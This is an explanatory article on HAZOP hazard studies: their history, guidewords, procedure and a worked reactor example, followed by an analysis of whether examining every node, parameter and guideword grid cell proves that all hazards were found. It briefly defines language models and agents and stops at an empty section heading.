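# Guideword coverage arguments in HAZOP, and whether they carry over to software, machine learning and language-model agents

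## What is a HAZOP study, and how is one carried out?

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team examines a design for ways the finished system could depart from what its designers intended. The team divides the design into parts and states what each part should do. It then applies a short list of guidewords (NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE and so on) to each part, asking how that kind of departure could happen and what would follow. "Operability" covers departures that hurt nobody but stop production or spoil the product. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants and have since applied it to railways, medical devices, written procedures and software. Because the team works through the combinations of part, property and guideword one by one, engineers often offer the finished record as evidence that they have identified all the hazards.

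### Origins

HAZOP originated at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company that was scaling up its plants quickly in the early 1960s and having trouble with them. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page, gives a different motive. ICI had reviewed how its divisions checked their designs and concluded that the quality of a check depended too heavily on who was on the team. It asked its method study experts, who specialised in breaking a job into steps and questioning each one, to devise a more formal method.

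The first recognisable HAZOP study was of a new phenol plant. The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of the ICI safety specialist who is sometimes wrongly credited with inventing the method, attributes the study to the production manager Ken Gee. Gee took "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, and applied it to the plant's design for three days a week over four months. His team had three people, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016). Rausand's *HAZOP* (2005) dates the method's beginning to 1963, while Crawley dates it to 1964. Crawley considers 1968 the true birth year, however, because ICI first ran the fully developed method then, on a boiler plant.

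ICI kept the technique to itself until 1974, when the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) began to offer courses with ICI tutors. The first course was full, which SCI connects with the Flixborough disaster shortly before. An explosion and fire at a caprolactam plant there killed 28 people on 1 June 1974 (*ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*). The Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, issued a guide with ICI in 1977, and offshore oil and gas companies adopted the method at about the same time. Food and water companies followed, mostly to look for contamination. HAZOP is now standard practice worldwide, according to IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments Delta HAZOP*.

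The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first international standard for HAZOP studies, IEC 61882, in 2001. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) is the British standard, with identical text. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced the first in March 2016 and is due to stay unchanged until 2028. Most of its revisions are to the wording. The consultancy Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) examines the revisions one by one and finds them consistent with what good practitioners in the process industries already did.

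### The vocabulary

IEC wrote its standard for many industries and chose general terms. Process engineers use "node" where the standard has "part", and "parameter" where it has "property" or "characteristic". The text below uses the process engineers' terms.

IEC (2016) defines a node as a "section of the system which is the subject of immediate study". It can be physical, such as a length of pipe with its pump, or logical, such as one step in an operating sequence. The only firm requirement is that the team can adequately state what the node is for. Nodes tend to be smaller where the system is more complex or the danger is higher.

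A parameter is a feature that identifies what is essential about a node. In a chemical plant the usual ones are flow, pressure, temperature, level and composition. IEC also suggests finding them more generally by describing a node as taking an input from a source, performing an activity on it, and sending the output to a destination. Input, activity, source and destination then become the parameters. IEC calls the choice "to some extent a subjective decision", since several sets of parameters may serve equally well.

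Design intent is the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies for those parameters. In an example from ASEMS Online, a tanker refuels a ship at sea through a hose. The intent for the hose, pump and valves is to move fuel from one tank to the other at 500 litres per minute and ambient temperature, with a pressure of at most 3 bar above atmospheric at the pump's discharge. Someone must set these figures before anyone can say whether the flow is too high or too low.

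A deviation is a departure from design intent, and a guideword is a word or phrase that names one type of deviation. Rausand writes the relation as guideword + parameter → deviation. For example, combining NO with flow gives "no flow", and combining MORE with temperature gives "temperature higher than intended". The 2001 edition had an entry for "deviation", but IEC removed it in 2016 and still used the word throughout.

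The standard has seven basic guidewords and four more for time and order. The examples in the right-hand column come from BSI or are modelled on its examples.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO (or NOT) | Complete negation of the intent | No flow |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature |
| AS WELL AS | Qualitative increase: the intent plus something extra | Impurities present; another step running at the same time |
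| PART OF | Qualitative decrease: only some of the intent | Only part of a fluid transfer takes place |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Reverse flow in a pipe; a reaction running backwards |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Cooling starts too soon |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Filtration starts too late |
| BEFORE | Too soon in a sequence | Heating comes before a step that it should follow |
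| AFTER | Too late in a sequence | Mixing comes after a step that it should precede |

A team may add words of its own, provided that it settles on them before the examination starts.

For each node, the guidewords and parameters form a grid, with guidewords as rows and parameters as columns. Each cell is a question for the team. Some cells stay empty because the combination has no clear meaning, as with REVERSE temperature. Others hold more than one deviation because the combination has several sensible readings, and the leader should then list them all.

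Practitioners have disagreed somewhat about how mechanically to fill the grid. Crawley complains that in the 1980s many chairmen read out every guideword against every parameter "in a staccato manner", even where the result was meaningless, and that teams became so used to this that they objected when a leader left out a combination for good reason. Leaders now usually strike out the pointless combinations in advance. Primatech adds that the team should still be free to propose interpretations the leader did not think of, and warns that US regulators may issue citations to companies that do not allow this.

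### The procedure

A HAZOP study needs a design that is detailed enough for the team to answer its questions but can still be changed. According to BSI, the best time is just before the designers freeze the design. The team works from drawings, which for a chemical plant are mainly piping and instrumentation diagrams. These show the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments and how they connect.

The 2001 edition recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. The leader should not be close to the design team. A recorder takes the minutes, a designer explains how the system would respond to a deviation, and a user explains what the deviation would mean in operation. Specialists and maintenance staff join as needed.

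1. The leader divides the system into nodes, marks them on the drawing and picks one to start with. The order normally follows the flow, from inputs to outputs.
2. Someone who knows the design explains the node's intent, and the team agrees on it and on the parameters that express it.
3. The leader takes one parameter and one guideword and puts them together. The team decides whether the resulting deviation is credible. If it is not, the leader goes on to the next.
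4. For a credible deviation the team looks in two directions, back to the possible causes and forward to the consequences. This distinguishes HAZOP from failure modes and effects analysis, an older relative that starts from the failure of a component and reasons only forward. One deviation may have several causes. In the refuelling example "no flow" has three: a closed valve before the pump, a closed valve after it, or a blocked line or filter. The first starves the pump of liquid and the other two make it push against a dead end, so the damage differs too.
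5. The team notes the safeguards already in the design, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and relief valves. A safeguard is no reason to stop discussing the deviation or to leave it out of the record.
6. The leader sums up and the recorder writes the result into a worksheet, with any action required and the name of the person who is to carry it out.
7. The leader moves on to the next reading of the same guideword, then the next guideword, then the next parameter. When the parameters run out, the leader marks the node as complete and the team starts on another.

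Some teams apply one guideword to all the parameters of a node before moving to the next guideword, instead of finishing one parameter at a time. According to the standard, the two orders in principle give the same results. Rausand adds that the team should consider each node in several modes of operation, including start-up, routine shutdown and emergency shutdown, because a pipe that is harmless in steady operation may be dangerous while it fills.

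The process is slow and tiring. Rausand recommends limiting a session to two hours. Crawley, writing from experience as a leader, warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and that the leader should then stop, even halfway through a node. The team's job is to find problems, and others usually do the redesign. The project manager must make sure someone follows up the actions, and should consider reconvening the team if the changes are large.

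A HAZOP team can record its results in full or by exception. In full recording, the worksheet has an entry for the result of every combination, including those that revealed no hazard or problem. Recording by exception keeps only the hazards and problems found, with their follow-up actions. It is far easier to read and manage, but it leaves no proof that the team was thorough, so BSI calls it a minimum, to be "used with care".

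### A worked example: two reactants and a reactor

BSI introduces the method with a simple example plant. Two liquids, A and B, are stored in separate supply tanks. Pump A continuously sends A, and pump B continuously sends B, through separate lines into a reactor, where they combine to form a product, C. The reactor must always contain more A than B, because it may explode if B is in excess.

The node is the line from A's tank to the reactor, including pump A. It has four parameters: the material (A), the activity (transfer, continuously, at a greater rate than B), the source (A's tank) and the destination (the reactor). BSI prints twelve worksheet rows for this node. Six of them, slightly shortened, show the pattern.

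| Guideword and parameter | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO transfer | No A moves | Pump A stopped; line blocked | Explosion | None shown | Measure the flow of A; add a low-flow alarm and a low-flow trip that stops pump B |
| MORE transfer | Flow of A too high | Wrong pump, or wrong size of impeller | Lower yield; large excess of A in the product | None | Check pump flows when commissioning the plant; revise the commissioning procedure |
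| LESS transfer | Flow of A too low | Line partly blocked; leak; weak pump | Explosion | None shown | Same as for NO transfer |
| AS WELL AS material A | Another fluid in the tank with A | Contaminated supply | Not known | Staff analyse every tanker load before unloading | Check the operating procedure |
| REVERSE transfer | Material flows from reactor to tank | Reactor pressure higher than pump discharge pressure | Reaction material contaminates A's tank | None shown | Consider a non-return valve |
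| OTHER THAN destination reactor | Nothing reaches the reactor | Line fracture | Pollution; possible explosion | Integrity of the piping | Check the piping design; make the low-flow trip fast enough to prevent an explosion |

For the first row, someone asks how there could be no transfer of A, and the team thinks of a stopped pump and a blocked line. Pump B would keep running, B would soon be in excess, and the reactor could explode. Nothing on the drawing would prevent this, so the team asks for a flow meter on line A that sounds an alarm and, if the flow falls too far, shuts down pump B.

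Later rows refine the safeguards proposed in earlier ones. A fractured line could stop the feed to the reactor within moments, so the trip from the first row has to act quickly. In another of BSI's twelve rows, which deals with leaks, the team asks for the flow sensor to be as close as possible to the reactor, presumably because a sensor upstream of a leak would register a normal flow of A even though some of it never reached the reactor.

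The danger depends on whether the flow of A is greater than the flow of B, and the intent for line A includes that condition explicitly. A small loss of flow on line A is harmless as long as A's flow remains greater than B's. For line B the guidewords are reversed, so MORE transfer is the dangerous deviation and LESS is only wasteful.

BSI kept this worksheet by exception. Of the 44 cells formed by combining four parameters with eleven guidewords, twelve have a row, and none of those rows uses PART OF or any of the four guidewords for time and order. The standard presents the worksheet as a simplified sample, so the gaps are not evidence against the method. But when a team records by exception, a reader cannot tell a cell that the team considered and dismissed from one that it never reached. BEFORE, for example, is relevant here, because if an operator starts pump B before pump A, the reactor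 will contain B and no A.

The same routine works on written instructions, with each instruction as a node. In another of BSI's examples, a worker makes a safety-critical plastic component, and one step is to add 0.5 kg of hardener. Applied to this step, the guideword MORE means too much hardener, which a faulty scale or an operator's slip could cause. The component may then be brittle enough to fail catastrophically. The existing safeguard is a weekly check of the scale, which the team considers inadequate, so it proposes buying the hardener in pre-weighed bags.

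### Safety cases, language models and agents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim, for instance that a plant is safe to operate at a given throughput, rests on smaller claims, which are supported by evidence such as test results, calculations, inspection records and the findings of studies. Regulators in several high-hazard industries require the operator to produce a safety case, and they can challenge any part of it. One of the smaller claims is nearly always that the operator has found the hazards, since an operator can't show that it controls a hazard it hasn't identified. A HAZOP record usually serves as evidence for this claim.

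A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, that learns from text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the developer has it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a document and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Further training shapes it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, as they would in an ordinary program. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The scaffold executes each action the model picks and returns the result as text, which the model uses to pick the next action. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty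 program may open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

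## What does examining every node, parameter and guideword prove?

An operator who includes a HAZOP record in a safety case relies on the argument that the team examined every combination of node, parameter and guideword, so it missed no hazard. HAZOP guidance differs on how much that argument can support.

### Strong and modest claims

ASEMS Online makes the strongest claim, telling Ministry of Defence staff that the guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems" and still leave room for imagination. Primatech is almost as confident about the guidewords. It writes in its general guide to the method that a team can generate any conceivable deviation by applying one of the standard words to a parameter. BSI was more careful in the 2001 standard, writing that HAZOP studies "seek to identify all hazards and operating problems", which states an aim without guaranteeing completeness.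 IEC deleted that sentence in 2016, but Primatech presumes that the committee did so because operability problems are hard to keep out of a study, so the deletion is poor evidence that the committee changed its mind about completeness.

Both editions of the standard give the guidewords a more modest role. IEC says they are there to "stimulate imaginative thinking", focus the study and draw out discussion, "thereby maximizing the chances of study completeness". BSI's 2001 list of limitations says that there can be no guarantee a study will find all the hazards, and that the study of a complex system should not depend entirely on HAZOP. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) agrees that neither HAZOP nor failure modes and effects analysis guarantees completeness, and calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk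 assessment.

Anyone writing a safety case needs to know which of these claims they are relying on. If the guidewords only prompt people to think, a full grid shows that competent people made a disciplined effort. If they ensure coverage, a full grid comes close to a proof. ASEMS Online itself makes a weaker claim when it sets out the aims of a study, which are to find all deviations from the way the design should work and the hazards "associated with these deviations". A hazard that involves no deviation is outside that aim. ASEMS Online also lists disadvantages of the method, including a focus on single failures and a dependence on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge. These are hard to reconcile with complete coverage of all possible problems.

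### The argument in five premises

Five premises are enough to make the conclusion follow.

1. The nodes and the connections between them make up the whole system.
2. The parameters express all the design intent that matters.
3. The guidewords exhaust the ways of departing from that intent.
4. Every hazard appears as a deviation at some node.
5. The team recognises the causes and consequences of each deviation it examines.

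Suppose a plant contains a hazard. By the fourth premise, it shows up somewhere as a deviation. That place is on the team's list because the list covers the whole system. The parameter that deviates is also listed, and one of the guidewords describes how it deviates, so the grid has a cell for this hazard. The team examines every cell, so it reaches this one and sees what could cause the deviation and what would follow. The same reasoning applies to any other hazard, so the team finds them all.

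The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. BSI's example plant shows how a premise can fail. Its reactor must always hold more of liquid A than of liquid B, or it could explode. A team that left line A out of the study would have no cell for a loss of flow in it. A team that listed the material, the source and the destination as parameters but forgot the transfer would have no such cell either. A team that used only the guidewords MORE and REVERSE would never ask about too little A. And if nobody on the team knew that an excess of B could cause an explosion, they would reach the right cell but write down only "poor yield".

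BSI states two of the premises as conditions for a comprehensive identification of hazards. The parameters must cover all relevant aspects of the design intent, and the guidewords must cover all deviations. BSI gives no procedure for checking either condition. The reader has to infer the remaining premises from its remarks on drawings, scope and limitations.

### Counting the cells

The method does ensure that somebody asked each question. A study with 10 nodes, 5 parameters at each node and the 7 basic guidewords has 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 combinations, or 35 per node. The leader can tick them off, and if the recorder keeps a full record, an auditor can later confirm that none is missing. Few other design reviews leave such a precise record of what was examined. Primatech allows two to four hours for a node of medium complexity, so the whole study would take 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three and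 a half to seven minutes per combination.

The number 350, however, depends on choices the team made about its lists. The plant is the same in every row of this table.

| The team's choice | Cells to examine |
|---|---|
| 10 nodes, 5 parameters, 7 guidewords | 350 |
| The same, but with the nodes merged in pairs to make 5 | 175 |
| The same as the first row, with one more parameter at each node | 420 |
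| The same as the first row, with the four guidewords for time and order added | 550 |

In each case the team can truthfully report that it examined 100% of the cells. The percentage measures progress through the lists of nodes, parameters and guidewords that the team wrote or adopted before it started. It doesn't measure how much of the plant's danger those lists capture, and a team could raise it by shortening them.

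The plant itself does not determine those lists. According to the standard, the choice of parameters is partly subjective, and Primatech says that "nodes cannot be defined uniquely for a process". One team may treat a long line with two valves as a single node and another may split it. Primatech expects equivalent results however the process is divided, but adds that nobody has proven this empirically. Primatech also gives some reason to doubt it, warning that companies may miss scenarios when they combine lines and vessels into "super nodes" to save time.

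A single combination of node, parameter and guideword can cover several deviations. To interpret AS WELL AS flow, for example, a team has to ask what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. Primatech gives two answers, a chemical reaction (such as a monomer turning solid and blocking the pipe) and foaming. A team that discussed only foaming would have examined the combination but missed the reaction. The leader can list the possible interpretations in advance, but that list can also omit deviations its writers didn't think of.

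Completeness relative to a list is still worth having. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) defended it against people who call completeness impossible. He advises analysts to fix an objective criterion, show that they have found every hazard that meets it, and then look for phenomena it does not cover and try to describe them. His own technique, Ontological Hazard Analysis, starts from a list of all the objects in a system, their properties and the relations between them. The hazards are the dangerous conditions that can be described in those terms, and he reports that with rigour and some luck analysts can list them all and show that none is missing.

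A HAZOP grid is a narrower criterion of this kind. Ladkin's vocabulary includes relations between objects from the start, but a HAZOP cell covers one parameter of one node. The grid therefore includes a relation only if someone writes it into the design intent, as BSI did with the requirement that A should flow faster than B.

Drew Rae, another contributor to the discussion, objected that analysts can settle completeness within a system only if they have a complete causal model of it for the properties of interest and keep that model accurate. Ladkin replied that, as far as he knew, his critics had never tried the technique. He compared their doubts with the long-standing view that formal methods, which use mathematical proofs about programs, were impractical. Firms now routinely use them to deliver critical software that is demonstrably free of run-time errors. This shows that exhaustive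 checking against a well-defined list is feasible. But run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, are only one class of fault, and a program free of them can still open the wrong valve.

His own example supports this. Daniel Jackson had used formal analysis to show that a hazard analysis in a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ontological Hazard Analysis to the same case and found features that Jackson had missed too. This reflects well on the technique, but it is also a reason not to treat any one vocabulary as final.

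Paul Bennett took a third position in the exchange, arguing that proof may be out of reach but engineers only have to make their best efforts with current, accepted techniques. A record of 350 examined cells is strong evidence that the team made that effort, but weaker evidence that no hazard remains. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from the Danish laboratory Risø, Taylor sets a standard between these two. The analyst should know which types of hazard the analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated. A HAZOP report can partly meet this standard, because BSI requires a list of the parts the team considered, with reasons for any it excluded, but the report can't list parts that nobody thought of.

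### What the drawings and the team must supply

The nodes make up the whole system only if the drawings show all of it. BSI requires an accurate and complete representation of the design, corrected if necessary before the examination begins, and warns that a HAZOP considers only the parts that appear on it. If a maintenance crew connects a temporary hose to the reactor during a shutdown and no drawing shows the hose, the grid has no cell for what flows through it. According to Primatech's comparison of the two texts, the 2016 edition softens the warning to say that activities missing from the drawing "might not always be considered". As partial remedies, it suggests applying extra prompts, such as access and maintenance, to a node and finishing with a "common sense check" against a checklist.

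Primatech's guide has another remedy, the global node, which represents the whole process or some aspect of it. The team uses it to examine events such as flooding or a loss of electric power, which can upset many nodes at once and don't belong to any one of them. All of these remedies help with omissions that somebody has anticipated, but they don't show that the longer list is sufficient.

The list of parameters has a similar weakness. Primatech's *Design Intent for HAZOP Studies* says there is no universal standard for what the intent of a process should include, and that most texts on the method pay little attention to the subject. Teams often pick parameters from a checklist, which likely causes them to miss scenarios. Primatech recommends writing out the intent of each node first and taking the parameters from that. But written intents tend to be incomplete too. According to BSI, most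 documents cover basic functions under normal conditions and rarely mention severe vibration, voltage surges or water hammer, the shock that runs through a pipe when flowing liquid stops abruptly. They don't usually mention ageing or corrosion either, so the team has to add all of these. In BSI's example, temperature is not among the four parameters of line A, and the team considers it only if someone treats it as a characteristic of the material.

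The method itself supports the coverage argument more strongly for the guidewords than for either of these lists, because the guidewords are abstract. Complete negation, increase, decrease, reversal and substitution apply to almost anything with a stated intent, and OTHER THAN covers many cases that the more specific words leave out. But guidewords are applied to the stated intent, so if the intent omits an aspect of the node, no guideword will restore it.

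Recognising a hazard depends on the people in the room, so ICI's old concern about checks that depend on who carries them out still applies. Primatech describes all the usual methods of process hazard analysis as brainstorming that relies on subjective judgement about what may happen and whether it is credible.

A cell counts as examined even when the team dismisses the deviation as not credible, so the tally doesn't distinguish correct dismissals from mistaken ones. Mistakes are more likely with reactive chemicals, whose hazards Primatech considers harder to identify than toxicity or fire. For these, it advises teams to include someone who understands the chemistry. It also recommends a senior engineer with no experience of the process, who can challenge what everyone else takes for granted, and a designated devil's advocate.

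Drawing on his own experience, Feltoe (2013) says in *HAZOP failure* that the leader is primarily responsible for the quality of a review, but warns that deficiencies in the organisation can also compromise it. Completed studies do miss hazards, and several researchers have tried to measure how many.

### When the plant works as intended

The premise that every hazard appears as a deviation is the easiest to overlook because it is built into the method. BSI defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and does not mention design intent. A system can harm people while every node does what its designer intended, and a search for deviations from intent has no cell for recording such a hazard.

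Suppose the reactor in BSI's example has a vent designed to release a small, steady amount of vapour from the product, C. If breathing a little C every day for ten years damages the lungs, the plant is dangerous even when the flow, the temperature and the vapour's destination all match the design. A team member who knows about C may notice the hazard, but the guidewords would not reveal it, because they prompt the team to look for deviations from the design.

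A mistaken intent is worse. If the designer had the chemistry backwards and the explosion hazard came from an excess of A, the intent for line A would require the dangerous condition. The team would fill in every cell, but it would record MORE transfer as wasteful and LESS transfer as explosive. It would then recommend a trip that stops pump B whenever the flow of A falls too low, which would keep A in excess. IEC places verification of the design intent outside the scope of a HAZOP study. The leader should confirm that the intent is correct, but the examination takes it as the baseline.

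The 2016 edition slightly further narrows what HAZOP looks for. It describes HAZOP as a tool for identifying risks, using a general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, where an effect is a deviation from the expected. Harm that the designers fully expect from normal operation, such as a known discharge into a river, does not fit this definition well.

One reply is to broaden the intent. If the vent is intended to release vapour without harming anyone, then lung damage is a deviation and the fourth premise becomes true by definition. Designers already do this with dangers they know about. BSI's example requires A to flow faster than B because somebody knew that the reactor could explode. For an unknown danger, broadening the intent helps very little, because it moves the difficulty from the fourth premise to the fifth. To negate "without harming anyone", the team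 must think of every way the vent could do harm, which is the question the grid was meant to break into smaller pieces.

Some of the standard's other requirements help. BSI has the leader review known hazards at the start of a study and suggests searching for past incidents with similar technology. IEC asks designers to identify foreseeable misuse of the system. This knowledge comes from experience, toxicology or earlier accidents, and the operator would need separate evidence to show that it is adequate.

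### Four tests of a decomposition

How a team divides a system largely determines whether the lists of nodes and parameters can plausibly cover it, and whether the team can trace a deviation from its cause to its effects. The division can't make the team more knowledgeable or the design intent harmless. The IEC standard doesn't set out tests for a decomposition, but four follow from what it requires of a design before a study can start and after it ends.

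1. The decomposition exists before the analysis. On a chemical plant the engineers draw the pipes and vessels in order to build them, and the HAZOP team marks its nodes on a drawing that other people made for another purpose. The team still chooses where one node stops and the next begins, but it can check that every line on the drawing belongs to some node. If the analysts had to invent the parts as they went along, they would tend to invent those whose failures they could already imagine, and nothing independent would show them a gap.

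2. Material or information moves only along listed connections. Liquid A gets from its tank to the reactor through line A, so a team that wants to know how too little A could arrive has a short list of places to look. The walls of the pipe enforce this. Leaks break the rule, and BSI's example handles them as a deviation in the destination. Heat, floodwater and a power cut can also reach several nodes without passing through a pipe, which is why practitioners need global nodes. A plant therefore passes this test approximately, with exceptions that engineers can mostly name. Where influence can travel from any part to any other, tracing causes and consequences has no natural end, and hazards that arise from several nodes together become harder to find.

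3. Each node has an intent that someone can state independently of its observed behaviour. The fuel hose in the ASEMS Online example should carry 500 litres per minute, and this was true before anyone switched on the pump. An engineer derives such figures from what the system has to do. If the only way to learn what a node should do were to watch what it does, the team would have no baseline, and MORE and LESS would have nothing to refer to. A faulty node would simply appear to have an unusual intent.

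4. The decomposition stays fixed until the next review. A HAZOP describes the design that the team had in front of it, which is why BSI asks for a system to assess every later change. Plants drift all the same. Operators replace a pump with a slightly larger one or leave a bypass open because it is convenient. BSI calls this "creeping change" and requires periodic reviews to counteract it, and many companies repeat their studies about every five years. That interval is reasonable for steel pipework, which changes slowly and usually with some paperwork. For a system that changed every week, most of the cells in a five-yearly record would describe something that no longer existed.

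## Are the standard guidewords enough, and what does "other than" add?

The third premise of the coverage argument is that the guidewords cover every way a node can depart from its intent. Whether this holds depends a lot on how a team reads OTHER THAN, although the guidewords are so general that it looks like the safest of the five premises. Read broadly, OTHER THAN makes the premise true by definition but gives the team almost no help in finding deviations.

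### How the seven words divide up departures

Primatech defines the seven basic guidewords by what happens to the intention. NO and OTHER THAN, for example, both mean that no part of the intention is achieved, but with NO nothing else happens, while with OTHER THAN something quite different does.

Behind these definitions are two questions about any outcome: how much of the intention happened, and did anything else happen too?

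| How much of the intention happens | Nothing else happens | Something else happens |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | The intended outcome, or MORE or LESS if the quantity is wrong | AS WELL AS |
| Some of it | PART OF | PART OF |
| None of it | NO | OTHER THAN, or REVERSE if the something else is the opposite |

Both questions always have an answer, so every outcome belongs in one of the six boxes, and every box that holds a departure has a guideword. The seven guidewords therefore cover every departure from an intent that fits this scheme, with OTHER THAN used only in the standard's narrow sense of complete substitution.

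Some intents can go wrong in ways the seven standard guidewords miss. Suppose a worker adds the right amount of the right hardener an hour late. All of the intention happened, nothing else did, and the quantity is correct, so none of the seven words applies unless the team treats the starting time as a quantity. The four extra words for time and order fill this gap, but other gaps have no standard word. For example, the flow through the tanker's hose might swing between 200 and 800 litres per minute and still average the intended 500. A team could examine MORE flow and LESS flow without considering how the repeated surging affects the couplings.

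Coverage is also weaker than it looks when only part of the intention happens, along with something else. If half a load of liquid A arrives topped up with water, PART OF describes the outcome correctly, but a team applying it will ask what is missing. AS WELL AS would prompt them to ask what was added, but by definition it applies only when all of the intention happens.

### One deviation, several words

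The guidewords also overlap. Primatech derives "chemical reaction" from AS WELL AS flow, as with the monomer that turns solid in the pipe, and also from OTHER THAN flow, which is the better choice if the reaction replaces the flow. MORE flow would be wrong in either case, because MORE refers to quantity and a reaction is a change of kind.

An error in the ratio of two materials fits even more guidewords. Primatech accepts OTHER THAN for an incorrect ratio, MORE or LESS if the ratio is too high or too low, and REVERSE if the two materials have swapped proportions. In BSI's example reactor, which may explode if B is in excess, a team that listed the ratio of A to B as a parameter could identify the excess of B under LESS, REVERSE or OTHER THAN.

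Even plain flow has this redundancy. If the intended flow is 500 litres per minute, zero flow and backward flow (a negative number) are both less than intended, so LESS logically includes NO and REVERSE. The separate words are still useful because the deviations have different causes. A partly blocked filter reduces the flow, a stopped pump ends it, and high pressure at the far end can reverse it.

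Overlap between cells doesn't weaken the coverage argument, because the team has two chances to notice a hazard that belongs in two cells. But it makes the cell count harder to interpret. The 35 cells of a node with five parameters may contain far fewer than 35 distinct deviations, or far more, because one cell can hold several.

### The catch-all

Take one parameter at one node. Let V be the set of all its possible outcomes and I the subset that the designer intends. The deviations are everything else, V \ I (the members of V that are not in I). If OTHER THAN means "anything other than the intent", it covers exactly that set, and every possible outcome is either intended or covered:

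I ∪ (V \ I) = V

This holds for any V and any I, even if the team knows no chemistry. It also makes the other six guidewords logically superfluous, since a list containing only OTHER THAN would be exhaustive.

Now let K be the set of outcomes that somebody on the team thinks of during the study. The team can examine only what is in K, so the deviations it misses are

V \ (I ∪ K)

OTHER THAN does not appear in that expression. The guideword can reduce what the team misses only by enlarging K, which happens when it prompts someone to think of something new. Read broadly, it amounts to asking the team "what else?"

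MORE and LESS enlarge K more dependably than OTHER THAN does. If the intended flow is 480 to 520 litres per minute, the deviations lie above 520 and below 480, and finding them takes no imagination. The substances that might be in line A have no such order. Someone who knows that the same supplier also delivers acid will suggest acid, but if nobody knows this, the team can mark OTHER THAN material as examined without having considered acid.

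Even when the parameter is a quantity, a team can name a range of deviations without examining all of it. MORE temperature covers a reactor that is 10 degrees too hot and one that is 150 degrees too hot. The product might darken in the first case and decompose violently in the second. A team that considers only the first case will record "spoiled product" and miss the decomposition.

Primatech's test for choosing the right guideword starts with a deviation that somebody already has in mind. A practitioner thinking of "missing component" asks which attribute of the process it concerns, finds that it is composition, and settles on PART OF because only part of the intention is achieved. The test therefore supports Primatech's claim that the standard words can generate "any conceivable deviation" only in the sense that any deviation someone thinks of can be given a guideword. For the coverage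 argument to hold, the guidewords must lead people to deviations that nobody had yet thought of.

De Jong (2004), in *Guidelines for the identification of hazards*, makes a similar point about air traffic control. The usual method there starts from a system's functions, asks how each could fail or degrade, and looks for the resulting hazards. De Jong observes that some hazards are only remotely connected with a failure. An analyst can attribute them to a function in hindsight, but would struggle to think of them by starting from the functions. He calls hazards that this method is unlikely to reach "functionally unimaginable". The method is not a HAZOP, but a guideword grid has the same weakness when a deviation is easy to classify afterwards but hard to think of beforehand.

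Teams also enter causes or consequences in cells meant for deviations. Primatech gives the example of a maintenance step, "replace gasket" (a gasket is the seal in a pipe joint). OTHER THAN should produce the deviation "incorrect gasket specification", but novices tend to write "leak", which is a consequence of fitting the wrong gasket. For "replace check valve" (a check valve lets liquid through in one direction only), REVERSE should produce "valve installed backwards". Novices offer "improper maintenance", which is a cause. The worksheet looks complete either way, but a team that starts from "leak" may go on to discuss corrosion and loose bolts and never ask how the wrong gasket got into the storeroom.

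### From a specific set to an example

An operator might prefer to defend the third premise by citing the international standard. The first edition, published by the IEC in 2001, gave some support for this. Its scope clause covers studies that use "the specific set of guide words defined in this document", and its introduction calls the words a "core set".

In the 2016 edition, IEC reduced the scope clause to studies "using guide words", without mentioning a specific set, and the introduction refers only to "a set". IEC also changed the title of the table of seven words from "Basic guide words and their generic meanings" to one that begins "Example of basic guide words", and made the same change to the table of words for time and order. The foreword doesn't mention the guidewords. It lists two significant technical changes, new terminology to match the International Organization for Standardization's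 vocabulary of risk and an improved case study of a procedure. Primatech's comparison of the two editions covers several other guideword revisions, but not this one.

IEC may have meant only to recognise existing practice, since the 2001 edition already let teams add their own words. The change doesn't show that the seven words are inadequate, but it does affect what an operator can claim by citing the standard. Under the first edition, "we carried out the study to IEC 61882" referred a reader to a particular list, which it no longer does under the second. According to Primatech, the new edition asks for the study's outputs to include the guidewords and properties the team used, so a reader can find out which they were. The operator can't simply point to the standard, and has to argue that those words were sufficient for that system.

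The 2016 edition also departs from its own definition of a guideword, a word or phrase for a specific type of deviation, by calling its extra prompts, such as access and maintenance, "non-specific guide words". These prompts are topics for a team to consider and don't specify a type of deviation, so they don't fit the two-question scheme. Primatech also criticizes the new case study, a procedure for sounding a horn in a yard where trains are parked, for confusing guidewords with deviations.

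Experience in the process industry suggests that no single list of guidewords suits every system. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s teams tended to study batch plants, which make a product in separate steps, as though they ran continuously. He writes that each step needed its own guidewords and parameters, and that teams did not necessarily identify many of the possible outcomes. Engineers who later applied the method to software and machine perception revised the guidewords again.

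### Baybutt's criticisms

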